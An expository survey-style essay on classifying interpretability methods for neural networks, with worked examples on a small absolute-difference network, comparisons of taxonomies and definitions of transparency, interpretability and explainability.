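# Classifying interpretability methods for neural networks, and mathematical analogies as explanations

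## What there is to explain in a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and outputs others, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Engineers use neural networks to recognise images, translate between languages, predict the course of an illness and run chatbots. They choose the general form of the function and a procedure that adjusts the numbers automatically, so a network can be very good at a task without anyone being able to say how it does it. Interpretability research tries to explain how networks do their tasks by producing interpretations, which are statements in human terms of what a network, or a part of it, represents or does.

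### Units, weights and layers

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe a deep network as a collection of neurons in a sequence of layers. Each neuron, or unit, receives numbers from the layer before it and does one simple computation with them. Typically it multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function φ. A unit with inputs x1 to xn then outputs

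a = φ(w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn + b),

and the number a is the unit's activation for that input. A common choice of φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The nonlinearity matters because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum, so without it a hundred layers could do no more than one.

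Here is a network small enough to read. It has two inputs, a hidden layer of two units (hidden because it lies between input and output) and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

The weights into h1 are 1 and −1, those into h2 are −1 and 1, both weights into y are 1, and every bias is zero.

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

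At (3, 1), the difference x1 − x2 is 2, so h1 outputs 2, while h2 receives −2 and outputs 0. At (1, 3), h1 outputs 0 and h2 outputs 2, so y is the same. For any inputs, at most one of the two differences is positive, and y equals that difference, or 0 if the inputs are equal. The network therefore computes the absolute difference |x1 − x2|.

### Where the weights come from

A person chose the weights above. In practice they come from training, which needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers on a set of examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. It works out, for each weight w, the rate at which the loss L changes as w changes, and then moves w a little way in the direction that reduces L:

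w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step.

Suppose the two output weights of the small network start at 0.5 instead of 1, and the first training example is (3, 1) with the right answer 2. The network outputs 0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · 0 = 1, so the squared error is 1. The loss changes with the first output weight at a rate of 2(1 − 2) · 2 = −4, so a step with η = 0.1 raises that weight from 0.5 to 0.9. The output for (3, 1) becomes 1.8 and the error drops to 0.04. The second output weight doesn't change because h2 is 0 on this example, and it will stay at 0.5 until there is an example where x2 is larger than x1.

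Weights therefore carry traces of the data. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) reports such traces in networks that play simple video games on a ten-by-ten grid. A grid cell where nothing appeared during training sent no signal, so its weights kept their small starting values. A plot of the first layer's weights is thus close to a map of where each kind of object appeared in the game.

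Training a network does not require anyone to know what its units end up doing. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms the network learns.

### Why having every weight is not enough

*Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) points out that the weights, together with the architecture (the plan of units and connections), fully specify a network's behaviour on all possible inputs. If a developer releases both, anyone who has them can run the network without necessarily understanding it. Sharkey and colleagues take understanding to mean being able to use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

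Part of the difficulty is that many different sets of weights compute the same function. In the small network, swapping h1 and h2, or doubling the weights into h1 and halving the weight out of it, changes the weights but not y. A single weight means little until one knows the others, and this problem gets worse as networks grow. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that is small by present standards, has 62 million parameters, according to *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020). Single units also often respond to several unrelated features of the input, which Sharkey and colleagues count as a reason to look for a way to divide networks into parts other than units.

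In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, could identify the tasks small networks were trained on from their raw weights. Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, repeated the test with four game-playing networks, and Astra named the right game in all 12 trials. Its accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the weights. They then trained networks on three games that the original experiment had not included, one of them a version of Whac-A-Mole. Astra located the nine holes and named that game every time, but it wrongly concluded that the player catches a mole by stepping on it. The player must also choose the action that otherwise does nothing while standing there.

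Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, saw something similar when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 examined image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers, but it mistook a network that sorts satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognises animals. Most of these results come from single runs with one model, so they are suggestive at best.

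In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) tried to determine how much of the difficulty lies in the weights and how much in the calculating. They trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients and planted a known relationship in the data, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. Given the weights but no tools, Astra recovered the relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it found the two-value relationship in one run of three. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did just as well when the tool hid the weights and only let it query the network's predictions. *Weight Oracles* (2026), which trains a language model specifically to read weights, also finds that the bottleneck is calculation. The model could learn single multiplications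 of weights and inputs, but stalled when it had to compose several of them with nonlinearities in one pass.

In one case, the weights did lead to understanding. Goworek and colleagues asked two language models to translate a network that Astra had written for the game Breakout into ordinary program code, using only the weights and without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But only 815 of that network's 20,486 weights differ from zero, and its units behave like on/off switches, because Astra worked out a strategy and then encoded it. A network trained on the same game uses nearly all of its weights.

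### Five different things to explain

Someone who asks for an explanation of the small network may want to know why it gave 2 at (3, 1). The answer is that x1 exceeded x2 by 2, which explains that particular output. A patient who asks why a model rated her at high risk also wants an explanation of one particular output.

The question may instead be about the function as a whole, in which case the answer is that the network computes an absolute difference. Montavon and colleagues call this functional understanding. It describes the network's inputs and outputs but not its inner workings.

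A question about an internal part is different again. What does h1 do? It measures by how much x1 exceeds x2. No statement about the function could have told us this, since other networks compute the same function by other means. Take one with a single hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output:

y = x1 − x2 + 2 · ReLU(x2 − x1).

It gives 2 at (3, 1) and at (1, 3) and agrees with the first network everywhere, but none of its units measures the excess of x1. Liu and Yang's result is limited in the same way. They could answer their questions by querying the predictions because those questions concerned the function, but querying could not have shown what each unit did. Sharkey and colleagues trace a shift in the field from asking why a model made a particular decision to asking how it solves a general class of problems. To answer the newer question, researchers study the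 network's parts.

The course of training needs its own explanation, because the final weights do not show how training reached them. In one stage of *Weight Oracles*, the model's accuracy stayed at about 10%, the level of chance, for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92% around step 2,200. Explaining the timing of that jump requires studying the training steps themselves.

Another thing to explain is why networks generalise, that is, why they do well on inputs that were not in their training data. Ahmed mentions that one of his networks, with well over 100,000 weights, reached 89% accuracy on new satellite photographs after training on 24 images. That many weights could fit 24 images in countless ways, most of them useless for any other image. Zhang and colleagues limit interpretability to the trained network and exclude this question, which they treat as one about neural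 networks in general, but other surveys include it.

### Local and global, post-hoc and built-in

Explanations also differ in how much of the input space they cover. Zhang and colleagues call an explanation local if it accounts for the prediction on an individual input, semi-local if it covers a group of similar inputs, and global if it covers the whole network. The formula x1 − x2 describes the small network exactly around (3, 1) and wherever else x1 is larger than x2, but at (1, 3) it gives −2 where the network gives 2. Treating a local explanation like this one as global also accounts for the failures in Liu and Yang's larger networks. Astra could not carry out the calculations it had planned, so it correctly worked out how the prediction changes around one typical patient, then presented that as a description of the whole network.

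Researchers apply post-hoc methods to a network after training it. The alternative is built-in interpretability, which means designing or training the network so that people can understand it. Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call this "ad-hoc" modelling in *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*. They note that a post-hoc method doesn't reduce performance, because it leaves the network unchanged. Building interpretability in can reduce performance considerably. In 2025 OpenAI presented an experimental language model with unusually sparse connections, which make it easier to trace what each part does. According to *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*, in the German magazine t3n, an OpenAI researcher estimated that the model was at most as capable as GPT-1, from 2018, though nobody had compared the two directly.

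### Faithfulness

An interpretation can be clear and convincing but still wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes, from plausibility, the degree to which people find the explanation convincing. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that the claim that a model is interpretable by design should be tested like any other.

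The formula |x1 − x2| matches the small network's outputs perfectly without being the network, and the programs translated from the Breakout network did the same on every state tested. Fan and colleagues' claim that no post-hoc interpretation can be wholly faithful, because one that matched the network perfectly would be the network, therefore seems too strong. But any account of a large trained network that is short enough to read will leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg accordingly want researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees, and to ask for which inputs and tasks an explanation is faithful enough to use.

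Different ways of measuring it can disagree. One method, which Montavon and colleagues describe, scores each input by multiplying it by the rate at which the output changes with it. For the small network at (3, 1), this gives x1 a score of 3 and x2 a score of −1, which add up to the output, 2. A common test of such scores is to erase an input and measure the change in output. Setting x1 to zero lowers the output from 2 to 1, and setting x2 to zero raises it from 2 to 3, so by that test the two inputs matter equally. Both calculations are correct, but the first divides the output among the inputs, while the second measures the effect of removing one. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces conflicts between existing measures to choices of this kind: which claim about the model the explanation expresses, which comparisons are relevant to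 that claim, and how to combine them.

This leads to three disputes. Surveys classify the methods in conflicting ways, and Fan and colleagues include a class they found in no earlier review, theories borrowed from mathematics and physics. Writers also disagree about whether interpretability differs from transparency, which means that a person can follow how the model itself works. Finally, a network's equations can resemble a differential equation or the equations for a magnet, and writers dispute whether such a resemblance explains what the network does.

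## How surveys classify the methods

There are now so many methods for explaining neural networks that classifying them has become a line of research. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) mentions six papers from 2021 alone that proposed a scheme. The choice of scheme affects which methods a reader compares and whether work such as the theory of training counts as interpretation. Some surveys sort the methods into a single tree of classes, some describe each method by its position on several independent axes, and some group methods first by what they explain.

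### One tree of classes

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, sort methods by the problem they solve. They define a black box as any model whose reasoning people cannot follow, whether or not it is a neural network. Model explanation means building a second, understandable model that imitates the black box on all inputs. For the absolute-difference network, this second model could be two rules: if x1 is larger than x2, output x1 − x2, and otherwise output x2 − x1. Outcome explanation covers only the reasons for a single output, such as the 2 at (3, 1). Model inspection produces a picture or a text that shows how the black box works or why it favours certain outputs. For example, a plot of y against x1, with x2 kept at 1, would show a V with its lowest point at x1 = 1. In transparent design, the developer trains an understandable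 model from the start, so there is no black box to explain. A common choice is a short decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions.

The best argument for this scheme is that its classes have exact definitions. Guidotti and colleagues write each problem as a function with specified inputs and outputs. Model explanation and inspection both take a black box and a dataset, but model explanation returns a model that covers every input, while inspection returns a representation of the black box's behaviour. They also explain how to judge a model that imitates the black box. Its fidelity is its agreement with the black box, for instance the proportion of inputs on which the two give the same answer, and its accuracy is its agreement with the truth. A researcher who knows what she needs to produce can find the relevant methods quickly. In addition to the four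 problems, the survey records the form of each explanation, the type of black box and the type of data.

Fan and colleagues' tree has more branches. It first separates post-hoc methods from methods that build in interpretability, then divides the post-hoc methods into seven classes and the built-in ones into two.

Feature analysis examines what units and layers respond to. In activation maximisation, a researcher searches for the input that makes a unit's activation as large as possible. If the inputs of the small network must lie between 0 and 10, h1 is largest at (10, 0). This shows that h1 responds to a high x1 and a low x2, but it doesn't show that h1 subtracts one from the other, because a unit that computes ReLU(x1 − 5x2) has its maximum in the same place. Inversion works backwards from a layer's activations to an input that would produce them. If Ω(x) stands for the activations at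 input x, and Ω0 for those the researcher observed, she looks for the x that minimises

‖Ω(x) − Ω0‖² + λR(x),

where R(x) is a penalty for inputs that look unnatural and λ sets its weight. At (3, 1) the hidden activations are 2 and 0. They are the same at (5, 3), and wherever else x1 exceeds x2 by 2, so inversion might return any of these inputs. Comparing the result with the original input reveals what the hidden layer has discarded, in this case the general level of the two numbers.

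Fan and colleagues' next class, model inspection, extracts facts about a network's structure and parameters. They consider it more trustworthy than feature analysis because it relies on analytical tools such as statistics. Saliency methods score input features by their importance to one output, and proxy methods build a simpler model that imitates the network.

Explaining by case means showing an example that the network treats as similar to the one in question. Wallace and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, looked for the training examples with the most similar hidden activations and calculated how many of them belonged to the expected class. On the small network, (5, 3) would be a perfect match for (3, 1), although neither number is the same. Fan and colleagues include counterfactual explanations here, which identify the smallest change to an input that would lead to a different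 output. One way to find such an input x′ is to minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the network, y′ is the output one wants and d adds up the sizes of the changes. To bring the output at (3, 1) down to 0, one can lower x1 to 1 or raise x2 to 3. Both take a total change of 2, so the formula doesn't favour either. The tie could matter to someone who has been refused a loan and can change only one of the two numbers.

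Explaining by text means generating a description in words. Fan and colleagues thought this was possible only for models with a language component, such as those that caption photographs. That limit no longer holds, because a second model can write the description, as GPT-6 Astra did for the game-playing networks. The class also includes attention maps, which show how strongly a captioning network weights each part of the image as it produces a word. Fan and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace's objection that attention maps do not correlate with other measures of importance and that altering the attention weights left predictions unchanged.

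The remaining post-hoc class is "advanced mathematical/physical analysis", which places a network in a theoretical framework, for example by treating it as a differential equation. It includes theories of why training succeeds, which functions networks can represent and why networks generalise. Fan and colleagues present the class as new and argue that interpretability needs this work as a solid foundation. They also warn that theorists sometimes make unrealistic assumptions to simplify the analysis.

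The two built-in classes are interpretable representation, where the developer adds a term to the loss that rewards a property such as sparsity, and model renovation, where she replaces parts of the network with parts that are easier to understand. Either can limit what the network can compute. For example, some researchers have required all weights to be non-negative so that units cannot cancel each other out. Such a network cannot compute the absolute difference, because its output cannot fall when an input rises.

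The advantage of this tree is its breadth. A new line of work can have its own branch even if it shares little with the others, which is how theory was included.

### Saliency, Shapley values and local proxies

Methods in the same class can produce different results even when they seem to address the same question. The simplest saliency method uses the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each input. Near (3, 1) the small network computes x1 − x2, so its gradient is (1, −1). By this measure the two inputs matter equally, in opposite directions.

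The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among the players. Here the players are the input features, and a feature that is absent takes a baseline value, usually zero. The score of feature i is the average amount it adds to the output when it joins the features already present:

φi = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · ( f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ).

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i, |S| is the number of features in S, and N is the total number of features. With two features, there are four cases to calculate.

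| Features present | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x1 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| x2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Both | (3, 1) | 2 |

Adding x1 raises the output by 3 if x2 is absent and by 1 if x2 is present, so its average contribution is 2. Adding x2 raises the output by 1 if x1 is absent and lowers it by 1 if x1 is present, so its average contribution is 0. The Shapley values are therefore (2, 0), and x2 appears not to matter. Fan and colleagues place both the gradient and the Shapley value in the saliency class. Both results are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change in a feature, while the Shapley value measures the effect of adding the feature, averaged over the possible combinations.

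Shapley values also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (0, 3) instead of (0, 0), the values at the same input become (−1, 0), because they now divide up the fall in output from 3 to 2. The amount of computation is another difficulty. Each additional feature doubles the number of cases, so an exact calculation for 20 features needs more than a million, and researchers use approximations.

Integrated gradients combine features of both approaches. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies the result by the distance each feature has moved:

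(xi − xi′) · ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα, with α going from 0 to 1,

where F is the network. On the way from (0, 0) to (3, 1), x1 is always larger than x2, so the gradient stays at (1, −1) and the scores are (3, −1). They add up to 2, as the Shapley values do, but divide it differently.

Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, required a saliency method to give identical scores to any two networks that compute the same function. This is reasonable if the scores are meant to explain the function. But the two networks for the absolute difference in the previous section would receive the same scores, although only one has a unit that measures how much x1 exceeds x2. A saliency method that meets the requirement therefore cannot explain how a network's parts produce its output.

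In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) defend methods that ignore a model's internal parts. These methods only query the model, so developers can use whichever model works best and choose an explanation that suits the user. Their own method, LIME, builds a local proxy. In the version that Fan and colleagues describe, LIME makes variations of the input by setting randomly chosen features to zero, runs the model on each variation, fits a linear formula to the results and uses the coefficients as the explanation.

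For (3, 1), the variations are the four cases in the table above. If all four count equally, the best linear formula is 0.5, plus 2 if x1 is present, plus 0 if x2 is present. Its coefficients, (2, 0), match the Shapley values, although the two methods can differ with more than two features. The formula is off by 0.5 in all four cases, including the one it is meant to explain. Very small variations around (3, 1) would produce x1 − x2, the local formula from the previous section, which is exact near (3, 1) but fails at (1, 3). LIME weights variations by their closeness to the original input, so its explanation depends on how closeness is defined.

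Fan and colleagues classify LIME as a proxy, and the gradient and the Shapley value as saliency methods. But on this network, LIME agrees with the Shapley value, and the gradient disagrees with both. Their classes group methods by how they work, and a user can infer little from them about which methods will give the same answer.

Other proxies approximate the network across all inputs. Some researchers train a decision tree on examples labeled by the network. Others extract rules from the weights, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of inputs. If a unit has n yes-or-no inputs, a rule can require each of them to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, so there are 3ⁿ possible rules, about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs. An early procedure called KT reduces this to 2ⁿ, about a million, by letting inputs with positive weights appear only as true and inputs with negative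 weights only as false.

### Independent axes

Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees and sensitivity analysis together as forms of explanation. Zhang and colleagues object that a decision tree is an explanation, while sensitivity analysis is a way of producing one. They instead describe every method on three axes. The first separates passive methods, their name for post-hoc ones, from active methods, which build interpretability into the network. The second is the type of explanation, which can be examples, attribution (scores for features, as in saliency methods), hidden semantics (the meaning of a unit or layer) or rules. The third is the explanation's coverage, which ranges from local through semi-local to global.

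Classifying methods along axes shows where two methods are alike and where they differ. Fan and colleagues' hierarchical taxonomy classes both LIME and a decision tree trained on a network's answers as proxies. On the axes, both are passive, but LIME gives a local attribution and the decision tree gives global rules. Someone who has to justify a single decision needs the local attribution, while someone who wants to check a model before using it needs the global rules.

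The axes allow 24 combinations, and Zhang and colleagues' table of the literature contains methods for 14 of them. One of the 10 empty combinations is passive methods that explain a hidden unit's activation for one input. Zhang and colleagues remark that many attribution methods could easily be adapted for this. In the small network, for example, the gradient of h1 at (3, 1) is as easy to calculate as that of y.

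Their ranking of explanations is harder to accept. It puts rules first in explanatory power because they are the most explicit, followed by hidden semantics, attribution and examples. Yet the two rules for the small network describe y perfectly but leave out h1, so they explain nothing to someone who wants to know what h1 does. Even KT, which derives its rules one layer at a time, ends by rewriting them to remove the hidden units.

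Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 50 surveys and merged their concepts into one scheme, which they illustrate with more than 50 methods. They found that earlier taxonomies were mostly shallow, restricted to a subfield, or little more than chapter headings, and that each of the detailed discussions included aspects the others had missed. Their scheme organizes traits of methods, such as whether a method needs access to the inside of the model. A developer could use it to list an application's requirements and then look for methods that meet them. However, Speith comments that a scheme as large as one proposed by Sokol and Flach, which has more than 30 dimensions, no longer gives an overview.

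### Starting from the object

*Explaining Explanations* (2018), by Gilpin and colleagues, classifies explanations by their focus. Some explain how a network processes data, some explain how it represents data internally, and others come from networks built to produce explanations. The survey links these classes to how explanations should be evaluated, which is the best reason for sorting them by what they explain. Testing the claim that the small network computes an absolute difference means comparing outputs over many inputs. Testing the claim that h1 measures the excess of x1 requires examining h1 itself, for example by setting it to zero at (3, 1) and observing that y falls from 2 to 0.

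Zhang and colleagues criticise this scheme for treating linear proxies, which are local, like rule extraction, which is usually global. The criticism is fair because a single output and the whole function are different objects of explanation, and a scheme based on objects should separate them. The class of explanation-producing networks fits even less well, because it is defined by a type of network rather than by what is explained. A stricter version would use the objects from the previous section: a single output, the function, an internal part, the course of training and the ability to generalise.

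According to Speith, Arya and colleagues organise methods by the questions a developer might ask when choosing one. This is close to sorting by object, but it also depends on the developer's circumstances, such as whether the model already exists.

### Nine methods in four surveys

The table below shows how the surveys classify nine methods. The last column comes from Speith, who compared how several surveys classify the same methods. He cites McDermid and colleagues as an example of classifying methods by result, meaning the output the user receives. Zhang and colleagues count all nine methods as passive, so their column gives only the other two axes. A dash means the survey, or in the last column Speith's comparison, does not list the method.

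| Method | Guidotti and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | McDermid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outcome explanation | Proxy | Attribution, local | Feature importance |
| Integrated gradients | Inspection | Saliency | Attribution, semi-local | Feature importance |
| Shapley values | Transparent design | Saliency | Attribution, local | Feature importance |
| Counterfactuals | – | Explaining by case | Rule, local | Examples |
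| Decision tree trained on a network's answers | Model explanation | Proxy | Rule, global | – |
| Influence functions (which training examples affected an output) | – | Inspection | Example, local | – |
| Concept vectors (how much a concept such as stripes affects an output) | – | Inspection | Attribution, global | – |
| Critical routes (which units an output depends on) | – | Inspection | Rule, local | – |
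| Visualising what units respond to | Inspection | Feature analysis | Hidden semantics, global | – |

Many of the differences arise because the surveys use different criteria. LIME builds a proxy, explains one outcome and returns scores for features, so all four placements in its row are correct. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a method may belong to several classes, depending on how you view it. This overlap is a problem for a tree only if readers assume its classes are mutually exclusive.

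A more serious problem arises when one scheme applies several criteria at once. Fan and colleagues define "explaining by text" by the form of the result, "proxy" by how the result is obtained, and "mathematical analysis" by the discipline that supplies the tools. So the three methods they place under "inspection" share little that a user would notice. One returns training examples, another a score for a concept, and the third a set of units. Zhang and colleagues classify each of the three differently, which is more informative.

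Guidotti and colleagues define their classes more carefully, but do not always follow the definitions. For Shapley values, they include a method by Kononenko and colleagues based on coalitional game theory. They list it under transparent design but describe it as a way to explain individual predictions of any black box, which is outcome explanation by their own definition. They also list inversion of image networks under transparent design, although it starts from a trained network.

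Surveys sometimes disagree even when they use the same criterion. Speith found that McDermid and colleagues call integrated gradients a gradient-based method and DeepLIFT, a related saliency method, a perturbation-based one. Samek and Müller instead say that integrated gradients works by perturbing the input and DeepLIFT by exploiting the structure of the network. Both descriptions of integrated gradients are accurate, since the method calculates gradients at a series of altered inputs, so it is a mistake to treat the two categories as alternatives.

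Surveys disagree about whether the method of critical routes produces an explanation. The method searches for a small set of units that is enough to preserve a network's output. Fan and colleagues present it as an exemplary case of inspection, because its results help to compress the network faithfully. Zhang and colleagues classify it under rules but consider its result more of an activation pattern than a real explanation, since nobody has said what the selected units mean. By the definition of interpretation as a statement in human terms, Zhang and colleagues are right, because a list of units is only evidence from which someone might develop an interpretation.

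This is also why mechanistic work, which studies what a network's parts do and how they work together, fits the older schemes poorly. In Fan and colleagues' tree, a statement about what h1 measures falls under feature analysis, while one about how h1 and h2 combine falls under inspection. Guidotti and colleagues would put all of it under inspection, together with plots of inputs against outputs, which can be drawn without looking inside the network. Zhang and colleagues come closest with hidden semantics, but that category concerns the meaning of particular units or layers and doesn't distinguish this meaning from an account of the whole mechanism. A scheme based on objects fits such work well, provided that "an internal part" can include several units and the connections between them.

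Newer results are easy to classify when they describe the function a network computes. For example, Guidotti and colleagues would classify the programs that language models translated from the Breakout network as model explanation, Fan and colleagues would classify them as a proxy, and Zhang and colleagues would classify them as passive, global rules.

Fan and colleagues' class of "mathematical and physical analysis" is new, but some of the work in it is not. It includes a line of information-theoretic work on training, and Guidotti and colleagues had already listed a study of this kind under "inspection". The class also omits some of the analogies in Fan and colleagues' own survey. They report under "proxies" that one type of network is equivalent to a system of fuzzy rules, and under "model renovation" that another corresponds to a method from signal processing. The work within the class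 would be split up if it were sorted by what it explains. The theory of infinitely wide networks mainly concerns training, while the comparison of certain networks with differential equations concerns how they transform an input. Zhang and colleagues leave out most such theory. An analogy's place in a survey does not show whether it explains anything.

### Choosing a classification

Speith reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and concluded that no single scheme would be enough. He divided the schemes into four approaches and suggested who might find each useful. Sorting methods by how they work suits people who develop them, while sorting by what they produce suits people choosing one for an application, who usually know what their users need. Sets of independent dimensions give researchers an overview of the field. Mixed schemes, which combine these criteria in one tree, suit newcomers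 because they cover so much. Speith based these suggestions on his own judgement and did not test them on readers.

He recommends mixed schemes, which is hard to reconcile with his criticism of them. Several of the papers he reviewed list simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation as if a method could be only one of the four. LIME plausibly fits all four, and newcomers are the readers least able to notice this.

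Speith makes three proposals. The first is to combine the approaches by adding two dimensions, how a method works and what it produces, to existing ones such as local or global, and to let a method have several values on the same dimension. Allowing several values removes many of the conflicts in the table, since LIME can be recorded as both a proxy and a source of feature scores. The second is a searchable database that applies the scheme to as many methods as possible. The third is a decision tree that leads users to a suitable method through a series of questions, perhaps with different versions for different fields.

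He also considers adding fidelity as a dimension, because an unfaithful explanation does more harm when the stakes are high. Fidelity would be difficult to record in a database of methods, because it depends on the network and the inputs as well as the method. Users would have to measure it in each case.

A tree suits a survey, where each method needs one main place, and Guidotti and colleagues' version also helps readers who already know what kind of result they need. Axes are better for comparing methods, choosing between them and finding untried combinations. To judge whether an explanation is correct, it is most useful to know its object, because that determines what evidence could count against it. A saliency map and a description of a hidden unit may both be post-hoc and concern the same photograph, but an experiment that refutes one may not count against the other.

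## Should interpretation be kept distinct from transparency?

The division between post-hoc and built-in methods depends on when a network is made understandable, not on what people then understand about it. A list of similar past cases can help a doctor judge a network's diagnosis without showing how the network reached it, while a description of the hidden units may reveal the mechanism but be of no use to the doctor. Some writers therefore treat interpreting a model and understanding how it works as separate goals. Others think an interpretation has little value unless it makes clearer how the model works.

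### Two questions about a model

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argued that researchers were using "interpretability" for several different ideas. It sorted these into transparency, which addresses the question "how does the model work?", and post-hoc explanations, which address "what else can the model tell me?", often without revealing the mechanism.

Lipton describes transparency at three levels. Simulatability means that a person can carry out every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns training; for a linear model, for example, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on previously unseen data.

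The small network for the absolute difference is simulatable, since anyone can work out y in a few seconds. It is also decomposable, because h1 and h2 each measure how far one input exceeds the other. But it lacks algorithmic transparency, because swapping the two hidden units doesn't change the loss, so training has no unique solution to reach.

A reasonable time is subjective, although Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition narrow the range to a few orders of magnitude. He concludes that a linear model with a huge number of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Decomposability also has difficulties, because a weight that looks easy to read can depend on which other inputs the model has. A model may link flu vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and immune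 deficiency.

Lipton treats post-hoc explanations separately partly because people already rely on them. Human brains have none of the three kinds of transparency, and we may make decisions by one process and explain them by another, but we still find each other's explanations informative. More importantly, the two kinds of claim need different evidence. Someone who says a model is transparent can demonstrate it on the model, while someone who offers a post-hoc explanation has to state its purpose and show that it achieves that purpose. Lipton mentions a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model chooses actions and another describes the strategy in words. They trained the second model to reproduce human players' explanations, so its descriptions could be plausible without being faithful.

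Montavon and colleagues seek a functional understanding of a network rather than a mechanistic one. They define two kinds of result, neither of which requires knowing what the hidden units do. An interpretation translates an abstract concept into something people can see or read, such as a picture of what the network treats as a typical boat. An explanation is the set of input features that contributed to one decision, such as the pixels that led the network to label a particular photograph "boat".

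### The same words with different meanings

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019) distinguish transparency, interpretability and explainability. A method is transparent if its designer can describe and justify how it gets its parameters from the training data and its outputs from new data. Interpretability means presenting some properties of the trained model in terms that people understand. Explainability also requires knowledge of the subject and a particular goal, so an algorithm usually cannot provide it alone. They also distinguish asking why a model made a decision from asking why it decided differently in a similar case. For example, the small network outputs 2 at (3, 1) because of both inputs, but it outputs 1 instead of 2 at (3, 2) because x2 changed.

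By their definition, a neural network is partly transparent. The model is transparent because anyone can write down its equations. Its design is less transparent because developers often choose the number and size of the layers by trial and error. The solution is also not fully transparent, because training is hard to reproduce.

In *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) object that simply providing all the parameters and the training procedure "appears to be cheating". For them, transparency concerns what is happening within a model, and explainability concerns why it produced an output. They judge both by interpretability, meaning how easily people can understand the account, and by faithfulness.

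*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses "interpretability" for the structure of a model and "explainability" for its scientific content. For example, astronomers have simple formulas for how the density of dark matter varies within a halo, the cloud of dark matter that surrounds a galaxy. The formulas are interpretable because astronomers know how each parameter changes the density curve, but they cannot explain why the curve has that shape.

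| Source | Transparency | Interpretability or interpretation | Explainability or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Understanding how the model works | General term for transparency and post-hoc explanation | Further information about a trained model, often without its mechanism |
| Montavon and colleagues | – | Translation of an abstract concept into something people can see or read | The features that contributed to one decision |
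| Roscher and colleagues | The designer can describe and justify the method | Properties of the trained model in understandable terms | Interpretation plus knowledge of the subject and a goal |
| Baan and colleagues | What is happening within the model | How easily people understand an account | Why the model produced an output |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Part of interpretability | Understanding or approximating the inner workings | Connecting an interpretation with knowledge of the subject |

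Replacing terms with their definitions resolves some apparent contradictions. Roscher and colleagues write that interpretability always involves data, while Gambhir and colleagues call it entirely independent of data. These claims are compatible because Gambhir and colleagues use the word for a property of the model's form, which Roscher and colleagues would mostly discuss under transparency.

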